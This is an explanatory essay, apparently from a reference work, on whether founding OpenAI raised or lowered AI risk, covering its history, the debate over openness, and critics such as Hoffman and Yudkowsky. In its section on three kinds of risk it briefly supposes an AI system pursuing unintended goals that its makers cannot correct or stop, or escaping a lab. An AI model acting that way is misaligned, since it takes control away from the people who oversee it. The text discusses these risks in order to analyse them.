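# Did Founding OpenAI Raise or Lower AI Risk? The Judgments Made in Hindsight

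## What was OpenAI founded to do, and how can its effect on risk be judged?

OpenAI is an American AI company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and they did not want any single company to control it. Eleven years later, OpenAI is one of the world's largest AI developers. The founders themselves disagree about whether founding it made AI safer or more dangerous, as do researchers who study AI risk and journalists who have written the company's history.

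### The history in outline

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google already had a strong AI group, Google Brain, so the purchase put a large share of the world's leading AI researchers in one company.

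OpenAI's founders presented their lab as an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared that one technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Some of them also distrusted DeepMind's Demis Hassabis personally. AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) that the backers, including Elon Musk, believed Google could not be trusted with the technology.

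Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced the new lab on 11 December 2015. Brockman, its chief technology officer, came from the same job at the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the research director, came from Google and was a leading researcher in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which trains layered networks on data. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. Seven more engineers and scientists completed the founding team. OpenAI (2015) gave the lab's goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without any need to make money. The lab would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

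The founders also wrote that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible, but the wording differs between two versions of the announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the day it was published for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. That copy has the phrase "as is possible safely", while the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". It is unclear when or why the texts diverged, but they describe different safety policies, because only the wording with "safely" limits distribution to what is safe.

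The announcement also mentioned $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others. OpenAI (2024) disclosed in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them by email to name a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others did not give. Most of the $1 billion never arrived. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

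The shortfall became a problem in 2017, as emails published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) show. In June, Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now run one very large experiment across hundreds of chips at once, so the smallest computing cluster a competitive lab needed was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI. The founders did not think a charity could raise that much. They agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but then fell out over who would run it.

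By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership, control of the board and the post of chief executive, and later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so the account is hardly neutral, but Michigan Public's independent report, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), gives the same outline. That report was written after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

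In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and $13 billion in total by 2023. With more computing power, OpenAI trained larger models. GPT-3, released in 2020, was a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions or write prose and code. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, seven years after OpenAI's founding. CTV News noted that it was the company's first consumer product. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days alongside a largely new board.

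OpenAI dropped the profit cap on 28 October 2025, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shareholders that must also pursue a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% at closing, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) 26%, and employees and other investors 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But all but one of the Foundation's directors were to sit on the company's board, so the two boards have largely the same members.

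As of early December 2026, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). That funding round would be twice what Sutskever once imagined the whole project would spend on hardware. But OpenAI does not dominate its field. In August, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic, a rival founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, was overtaking it on revenue.

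### Three kinds of risk

In this dispute, AI risk means the chance of very large harm from advanced AI. The harm could come about in three ways. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. In misuse, the system helps a user do something terrible, such as create a new pathogen or attack a power grid. In a concentration of power, AI gives one company, government or person such a large economic or military advantage that nobody else can hold them to account.

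The founders considered all of these risks to some degree. They warned about the damage AI could do "if built or used incorrectly," which covers loss of control and misuse, and they wanted AI to be evenly distributed, which addresses concentrated power.

One event can raise some of these risks and lower others. Suppose a single company leads the field and a second lab opens to challenge it. The challenger makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives the leader a reason to hurry, which may leave less time for testing, and it adds one more organisation from which a dangerous system could leak or escape. Suppose, hypothetically, that the new lab cuts the chance of a disastrous concentration of power from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of a disastrous loss of control from 5% to 8%. The sum of the two falls from 15% to 14%. But someone who thinks that losing control of AI could mean human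 extinction, while people can eventually overthrow a monopoly, will say that the world became more dangerous. People who accept the same probabilities can therefore disagree about whether the new lab reduced risk, because they disagree about which disaster is worse.

A lab founded to prevent a concentration of power can also create one. In 2017, OpenAI executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator" if he got the control he wanted, according to court documents recounted by Axios.

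### What a verdict can mean

Someone who calls the founding of OpenAI a mistake may mean that the founders had bad motives, that bad things happened afterwards, that OpenAI caused those things, or that the founders should have known better in 2015. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The founders' motives don't settle whether OpenAI raised or lowered risk. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman told Musk by email that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". That is decent evidence that the founders were thinking about safety, but entirely sincere people could still have started a dangerous race. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked Axios after the 2026 trial, "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?"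 Even if he is right that the real driver is power, power-hungry people could have broken up a dangerous monopoly.

It is easy to mistake what followed OpenAI's founding for what OpenAI caused. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman calls iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard. The policy means releasing successive models to the public so that society and developers can learn from using them. Even if it has become standard, other companies had their own commercial reasons to release products in stages, so the spread of the practice does not by itself show that OpenAI's example caused it. The same caution applies to critics who blame OpenAI for everything that has gone wrong in AI since 2015.

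Whether the choice was reasonable depends on what the founders could have known when they made it. They did not expect to need billions of dollars. The announcement said they would spend only a tiny fraction of the pledged money in the next few years, and in February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that the field lacked "key ideas", which come from top people, and that large clusters mattered less. Given that view, a modest nonprofit full of excellent researchers was a sensible design. Seventeen months later, Sutskever had come to think that hardware limits what researchers can discover, and the design no longer fitted. The founders did have at least one warning, though, when Musk objected in November 2015 that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

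The founding made possible the company formed in 2019 and the release of ChatGPT, so their consequences belong in any estimate of how the founding affected risk. Those consequences count for much less in judging the people who met in 2015, unless they could have foreseen them.

### Counterfactual effect

OpenAI's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had not been founded. If OpenAI published a useful safety technique in 2017 that another lab would have published in 2018, it deserves credit for one year of earlier use, not for all the use that followed. The same rule applies to harms. If OpenAI released a product that set off a reckless scramble among its competitors, and another company would have set off the same scramble a year later, OpenAI is responsible only for the extra year.

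The importance of a year varies a good deal. A safety technique that arrives a year early does little if nobody has a system that needs it yet, but having one year less of warning before very powerful AI arrives could be extremely harmful.

The harder problem is describing what would have happened without OpenAI. Its founders would still have had their money and their worries. Sutskever might well have stayed at Google, which would have strengthened the company already leading the field. Musk might have funded a different challenger. According to OpenAI, when he left in 2018 he told his colleagues that Google and DeepMind needed a serious competitor and that he would build one at Tesla. He did not launch his own AI company, xAI, until 2023. That gap could mean that a substitute for OpenAI would have been slow to appear, or that Musk felt less urgency because OpenAI already existed, and the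 record does not establish which.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI, so estimates of its effect have to rely on indirect evidence. Useful evidence includes how close other labs already were to the same result, what rivals wrote in private about why they changed their plans, and whether those rivals had the money and the will to act anyway. Such evidence can support a rough range, but not an exact figure.

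### How a new lab changes risk

A new AI lab can affect risk through five main channels: when powerful AI arrives, how much safety knowledge exists by then, how many developers compete and how careful they are, who holds power, and how governments and the public respond.

A new lab changes when advanced AI arrives because it adds people, money and ideas, and because its successes may persuade others to spend more. Most people who worry about AI risk think an earlier arrival is worse, since it leaves less time to prepare. The counterargument is that if computing power piles up unused while nobody builds large AI systems (a "compute overhang"), progress may jump suddenly once somebody does. Earlier, more gradual progress could be easier to manage.

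A lab's contribution to safety knowledge has to be weighed together with its effect on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose a lab advances safety research by one year but brings powerful AI forward by two. When that AI arrives, people will know a year's worth less about controlling it than they would have without the lab, even though every safety paper was useful. The comparison changes if researchers can learn some of what they need only by working with advanced models. Altman makes a version of this point in *Ten years*, where he recalls that developing the technology without experience of running it in the real world "didn't seem quite right".

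The usual fear about competition is that it creates race dynamics, the pressure to move faster or take less care because a rival may get there first. Safety-minded people can add to that pressure. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever listed what OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI", beginning with having the best AI results each year and ending with securing an overwhelming advantage in hardware. A rival lab that learned of such a plan would have a strong reason to speed up, whatever the motive behind it. But a newcomer can also make its competitors more careful by adopting a precaution that customers, employees or regulators then expect of everyone.

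Who holds power depends on more than the number of labs. A challenger weakens a monopoly only to the extent that it stays independent, and the cost of computing led OpenAI into a close partnership with Microsoft, a company about as large as Google. Who controls the challenger from inside also matters, and that was the subject of the quarrel with Musk.

ChatGPT drew the attention of governments and the public by making AI visible to hundreds of millions of people. In Altman's words, AGI "was no longer a crazy thing to consider" after GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023. This attention can bring regulation and money for safety research, but it can also lead governments to treat AI as a contest between nations. OpenAI's founders discussed that possibility long before they had a product. In July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan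 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and commented that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of that year, become a for-profit company from 2018, and later become a government project, for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date.

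## Did openness hold up as a safety strategy?

OpenAI's founders had a specific remedy for the concentration of power: share AI research and spread AI widely, so that no company could keep the technology to itself. Altman and Musk explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy when they launched the lab. The openness premise, as they described it, is an argument in three steps:

1. The main danger is that one company or person will control an AI far stronger than anyone else's.
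2. If many people have AIs of similar strength, those AIs will act as counterweights to any one that does harm.
3. People who want to prevent harm gain at least as much from wide access as people who want to cause it.

If all three are true, sharing AI is safer than guarding it. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could stop one who had the only powerful AI. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted the exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) and argued that the founders were making a serious mistake.

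Part of the trouble is that "open" can describe several practices. A lab can publish papers about its methods, though readers will still need hardware, data and engineers to use them. It can release a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which lets anyone with suitable computers run or alter it. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Or a lab can let the public use the model on the lab's own servers and still refuse a request or ban a user. Altman told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone", which sounded like a promise to do all of this.

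### The early objections

Alexander thought the founders were worrying about malicious developers when they should have worried about careless ones. Anyone who could control a superintelligent AI, even Dr. Evil, would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral would win if they started together. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a long head start. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, he loses that head start, because Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on. Openness therefore lets the least careful developer determine how soon such an AI is used.

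This argument depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness makes sense, because the remaining worry is who owns the AIs. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in about a month, leaving no time for counterweights to form.

He also thought the founders had misjudged the stakes. Governments can break up a monopoly, and competitors can overtake one that looks unbeatable, as Apple and Google did with Microsoft, but nobody can reverse human extinction. His confidence in governments is the weakest part of the essay. He reasoned that a company could overpower a government only in a hard takeoff, when AI improves too quickly for officials to react, and that openness would fail in that case anyway. But a company might also gain power slowly, with the government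 as a willing customer.

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a rival lab, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned him that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all for safety and could be "actually very dangerous". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* redacts the sender's name, but The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) identifies him. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but that has no bearing on whether he was right.

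Bill Hibbard replied directly to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need computing on a very large scale. If so, Dr. Amoral could not simply download a design and switch it on, because he would also need a data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide. Hibbard was more afraid of large secret projects and wanted to turn public opinion against them.

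The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's view, examined the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He judged that more openness would mostly do good in the short run, since more people could use and improve the technology. The long-run effects were harder to assess and depended on what a lab was open about. Openness about safety methods and a lab's goals looked good. Openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives, to the point where a developer could not win while using any safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance.

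Suppose a leading lab is a year ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can stop to do that work and still be ahead. If published research has cut its lead to one month, a rival could overtake it while it stops. But a narrow lead also makes it harder for any one developer to monopolise AI, which OpenAI wanted to prevent. Bostrom's answer also depended on whose interests count. People alive today may gain from faster progress, for example through medical advances in their lifetimes, so they have a reason to accept some extra risk. For future generations, a delay of a few years matters very little compared with whether humanity survives.

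Safety researchers disagreed about openness. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, noted the split that summer in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values, and she suggested asking which aspects of the research should be open and which closed.

### How OpenAI became less open

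Musk forwarded Hassabis's warning to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly and accepted much of it, agreeing that OpenAI should become "less open" as researchers came nearer to building AI. He took the "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

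Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director was privately defending openness mainly as a way to hire people. Musk had similarly told Altman a few days before the announcement that its whole point was to attract top talent. But the founders were not hiding a settled plan to abandon openness. In June 2015 Altman had proposed an ongoing conversation about what to open-source. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, saying that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but might later hold back something dangerous. Altman's unqualified promise to Levy went further than his colleagues or his own earlier emails would have supported.

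In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, gave Musk a competitive reason for secrecy. He wrote that if the lab could not seriously compete with Google, its open research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and use it on a far larger scale. Musk passed the note on and endorsed it, although its main proposal was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. In April, OpenAI published a Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow on the way to AGI. The company wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This division is close to Bostrom's distinction. The Charter's sentence on publishing did not mention competition.

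OpenAI first held back a major model, GPT-2, in early 2019. The language model could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, and the company feared that people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. It initially released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, followed by a medium version in May, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. It also shared versions with outside partners who studied them.

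Many AI researchers were unimpressed, and some saw a publicity stunt, as Vice recalled in *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not to Be*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, which also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them.

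Other people also copied the model while OpenAI was withholding it. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy institute, counted several full or partial replications during 2019. Conor Leahy, an independent programmer, said he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but later decided against it. By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse" and acknowledged that motivated people can replicate language models even when the originals aren't released.

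That result is evidence that withholding a model delays others by months at most when the method is public and the hardware is affordable. It does not show much about whether openness is dangerous, because GPT-2 was probably too weak to do serious harm however OpenAI released it.

OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its main models with GPT-3 in 2020. Customers sent their requests to OpenAI's servers, and Microsoft got an exclusive licence to the model itself. Musk complained publicly that this seemed like "the opposite of open". In text messages in The Verge's collection, Altman told him that OpenAI could not keep up with DeepMind without many billions of dollars. Altman said it would still offer everyone access to its most powerful models, and Musk replied that OpenAI should at least change its name.

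In 2022 OpenAI removed the words "open source" from its certificate of incorporation. During the 2026 trial, its lawyers said it had stopped being open source to avoid speeding up competitors, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But competition could also be a reason to open-source more. In 2022 messages disclosed in the same case, Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source efforts did not go far enough to hurt Stability AI, a rival that gave away its image generator.

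OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page report that did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. When The Verge asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said open-sourcing AGI makes no sense if it is going to be extraordinarily powerful. But he added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*.

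The next month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever accepted that openness prevents a concentration of power among those who build AI, and called it "a great thing" for weaker models. He said openness would become "obviously irresponsible" at some level of capability, though he left that level open to debate. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including the paperwork and hiring. When asked whether this reasoning or money had led OpenAI to close its models, he said that current models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason.

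Sutskever had already decided by January 2016 that OpenAI should not share the science of very powerful AI, so when he said "we were wrong" in 2023, he was retracting the simpler position that OpenAI had presented to the public.

Secrecy also creates safety risks. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told The Verge that without knowing what data GPT-4 had learned from, outsiders would struggle to judge where they could safely use it. OpenAI's reports on its later models have included many test results, but readers still have to trust the company for much of the information they would need to check those results.

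### The return of open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. On January 31 a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights too. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," Altman wrote. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. Many headlines left out this qualification, but Willison (2025) included it. Altman also conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. He gave no new safety argument for openness, but a competitor was now winning users and prestige by giving its models away.

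OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a pair of models that anyone could download, alter and sell. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and they were less capable than its best closed models. As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months.

Musk took the argument about the word "open" to court. He testified in 2026 that he had favoured the name because "the 'open' in OpenAI represents open source" (Robertson, 2026). His emails from before the launch give this some support. In November 2015 he suggested calling the lab "Freemind", to convey that its AI would be "freely available to all".

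But OpenAI had been citing Musk's "Yup" since 2024 as proof that he knew the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. Its lawyer told jurors that there was no record of any promise to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On cross-examination, Musk acknowledged that his own company, xAI, had not open-sourced its most current models, according to The Mendocino Voice. The jury did not have to decide what "open" meant, because it found that he had sued too late. The documents favor OpenAI's side of the dispute about what Musk knew, though he has a fair point about what the public heard.

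### How the three premises fared

The fear that one company would control AI was reasonable in 2015, when Google employed so many of the field's leading researchers. No monopoly has formed since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now train frontier models, and Chinese developers are not far behind. OpenAI's openness did little to bring this about, because the company became a serious rival to Google after it had stopped sharing its best models. Openness in the field as a whole did help, and much of it came from Google. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their work regularly when OpenAI launched, so much of the sharing would have happened without OpenAI.

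The absence of a monopoly does not settle whether a single controller is the *main* danger. Alexander could accept everything in the last paragraph and still say that the founders had guarded against the lesser danger.

The idea that wide access creates counterweights has done better than its critics expected. DeepSeek's release narrowed OpenAI's lead and gave a capable model to people independent of OpenAI. The founders had hoped for roughly this kind of check on a leading developer, except that the leader was now OpenAI. But in 2016 Brockman had added the condition that the many AIs would need to have "about the same capabilities". A gap of some months may not matter while progress is steady, but it could be decisive if AI begins to improve very quickly.

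Hardware limits the counterweights too. Someone who downloads a large model does not get a data centre with it, and an organisation that can run a million copies has an advantage over a person who can run one. Hibbard's point about computing makes Dr. Amoral less likely to be a lone amateur, but it also means that the effective counterweights will be companies and governments, rather than the individuals Altman and Musk had talked of empowering.

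OpenAI's later definition of openness supports this premise even less. In its 2024 reply to Musk, OpenAI pointed to the free version of ChatGPT as a way of giving people broad access to powerful AI. Those users do benefit, and in that sense the company has spread the technology more widely than any published paper could. But OpenAI can alter the model, raise the price or close an account, so people who depend on its servers are in a poor position to act as a check on it.

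The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is the least certain of the three. Altman's answer to Levy relied on good people outnumbering bad ones, which helps only where numbers matter. In computer security, a defender with the same AI as the attacker may find a flaw first and repair it for everyone. With a new pathogen, the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders must develop a treatment, manufacture it and reach millions of people. Wide access could therefore be safe for one use of a model and disastrous for another, and releasing the weights allows both uses. The harms visible when GPT-4 came out, such as scammers cloning the voices of their victims' relatives, were far smaller than those Alexander and Hassabis had in mind.

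Alexander's scenario, in which AI jumps from cow-level to superhuman ability in a month, has not come about either. AI has improved through a long series of models over eleven years. In the early years, at least, the world looked more like the one in which he thought openness made sense. But his Dr. Amoral argument applies even without a one-month takeoff if, for some period, careful developers want to wait and careless ones can use what the careful ones have published.

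### Did openness fail, or did OpenAI abandon it?

OpenAI hardly tried openness at the frontier, so its history cannot show that the strategy failed there. It came closest with GPT-2, one of the strongest language models of its day, which it released in full about nine months after announcing it. It has kept its most capable models closed since then. Chinese developers now provide a better test, because they are releasing much stronger models openly. Those releases have not yet caused the catastrophe that critics feared, but they do not show that the next generation will be equally harmless.

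OpenAI gave up openness mainly because of competition. Sutskever said so twice in 2023, the lawyers' account of the 2022 amendment matches his, and OpenAI partly returned to open weights when a rival made secrecy look like a disadvantage. The safety argument was sincere, since the founders had discussed it from the beginning and it guided the GPT-2 release. But according to Sutskever, safety did not yet require the secrecy that OpenAI adopted.

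"Competition" here covers more than profit. OpenAI's leaders believed they needed to match DeepMind to have any influence over how AGI turned out, and a company that thinks its rivals are reckless has a safety reason not to help them. It is almost impossible to tell that motive from an ordinary wish to protect a product, because both lead to the same decision.

Sutskever's threshold also leaves open who should decide when a model has become too dangerous to share. OpenAI has so far reserved that judgment for itself. In principles published in April 2026, it foresaw periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*. If such a period comes, a few companies will choose who can use the most powerful AI, which the founders meant openness to prevent.

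## What did AI-risk critics object to, and who answered them?

Alexander and Bostrom had worried about what OpenAI would share. Other critics thought the lab would do harm even if it shared nothing, because it would make AI more powerful before anyone knew how to control it. They feared that humans would lose control of AI and might even go extinct. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, and several knew OpenAI's researchers personally.

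### Hoffman's dilemma

Ben Hoffman, a blogger in that community, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that founding OpenAI was a mistake whether or not the research there and at DeepMind ever led to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He did not know whether it would.

If the research does lead there, Hoffman thought, a credible competitor would take away the lead that DeepMind, until then the standout lab, needed to stop and check its work. Bostrom saw the same danger in narrow leads. However dangerous DeepMind had been on its own, Hoffman wrote, competition made it more dangerous. Mistrust makes this worse. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so one may skip some safety work to get ahead of a rival it considers reckless. The rival sees the haste, concludes that the first team is about to destroy the world, and releases its own system before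 it is sure the system is safe.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was doing useful computer science, and publishing it was good. But by presenting this work as a route to safe superintelligence, OpenAI drew money, talent and attention away from the few groups that studied the problem directly. He named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He pointed to a large grant that the foundation Open Philanthropy had just made to OpenAI, and to the time the foundation's director would now spend on OpenAI's board.

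Hoffman could not see how it made sense for the same organisation to do safety research and try to make AI more powerful. He did not think OpenAI's staff were insincere, and he praised Paul Christiano, a safety researcher there and his former housemate, for his care.

We now have a good idea which case applies. OpenAI's research led to the GPT models, and in September 2026 the company described how AI was speeding up its own work (Fortune, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Hoffman had expected the wrong case, as had many others. In the comments on his post, someone from a machine learning start-up wrote that existing models struggled with fairly simple language tasks, and that nobody at the firm could imagine how solving such problems would suddenly produce a general superintelligence.

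That makes the competition argument the important one, and it depends on what DeepMind would have done with its lead. Hoffman assumed DeepMind would have used it to be cautious. But DeepMind belonged to Google, which might have wanted products sooner, and other technology companies were also hiring deep learning researchers, so the lead could have shrunk even without OpenAI.

Hoffman also thought that racing does most of its damage in a sudden takeoff like the one Alexander feared. The gradual progress so far doesn't prove Hoffman wrong, because such a takeoff would begin with AI that speeds up AI research.

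Hoffman's prediction about diverted resources has a mixed record. He suspected that groups working on the long-run problem would struggle to raise money and recruit, but the field as a whole grew a great deal. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in 2021 for people working on extreme risks. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reports that it spent about $105,000 a month on rent and food, and that some 500 to 600 people had used the space by early 2023. But in the same post Ben Pace, who helped run the office, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting resources while groups whose principles he trusted more, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed or gone without support. The groups Hoffman wanted to protect did badly while the field grew, though it is hard to say how much OpenAI was responsible.

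In his first sentence, Hoffman claimed that OpenAI makes humanity less safe *if* people can do anything now about superintelligence. If nobody could do much about it in 2017, then speeding up the race lost little useful time, and diverting a grant lost little useful research. Many people at OpenAI believed something close to this. They expected safety researchers to achieve little so long before powerful AI existed, and they cared more about who would build it. Much of the later argument is about this disagreement.

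Hoffman also reported that he had talked to many people in the AI risk community about OpenAI. They often tried to make the best possible case for it, but he found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. This is only his account of his own conversations, and people who liked the idea had probably gone to work there.

Christiano had defended a similar idea before the launch. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce risk by entering the field, even if it paid for work that might speed up very advanced AI, because it could push other researchers towards safety. He acknowledged that faster progress might leave society less prepared, and was highly uncertain about the overall effect of speeding AI up. He was talking about a hypothetical funder, not a lab that had promised to share its work with everyone.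 So Hoffman may have been right that nobody he knew would defend OpenAI's particular design, but a person could fear AI and still think that safety-minded people should help build it.

### Yudkowsky's verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further than Hoffman. He is one of the founders of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their creators want. In 2000 he set up the institute that later became MIRI, and in 2009 LessWrong, according to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives was as important, which would include Musk's rockets and electric cars. Big Think quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025 that the day OpenAI launched "was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this."

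In remarks collected by Quotewise, he said that OpenAI came out of a conference about what to do about the looming risk of AI disaster. In his view, the founders thought the danger was secret elites getting hold of AI, when the trouble was that "nobody knows how to build the thing". If any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, he reasoned, it hardly matters who owns it. Spreading the technology only increases the number of people who can set off the disaster, and speeding it up leaves less time to learn how to prevent one.

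This also explains why he dates his despair to the launch rather than to GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Rich and intelligent people had heard the warning, taken it seriously and responded by founding another AI lab. He took that as a sign of how humanity would handle the problem.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to avoid if you share his premise. Someone who thinks careful developers have a decent chance of controlling superintelligence will disagree, because then it matters a lot who builds it first. In April 2022 he estimated humanity's chance of survival at 0%, TIME reported.

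But to conclude that OpenAI's launch trashed humanity's chances, one must also believe that it destroyed something that was working. Yudkowsky said that there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people who might build AGI, but he gave much less support for this historical claim than for his pessimism about alignment.

Altman answered him on 3 February 2023, tweeting that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, described the tweet as a retort, since Yudkowsky had recently been blaming Altman and his peers for what he saw as humanity's coming demise.

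It may well have been a retort, but there is some truth to it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Musk's path to OpenAI is further support. In Hoffman's account, arguments by Yudkowsky and Bostrom persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous, and he hoped a colony on Mars could serve as a refuge, but Demis Hassabis told him that AI would follow people there.

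This suggests that warnings about AI helped to produce the labs that the warnings were about, though it doesn't make Yudkowsky responsible for a lab whose plan he thought disastrous.

### The argument on LessWrong

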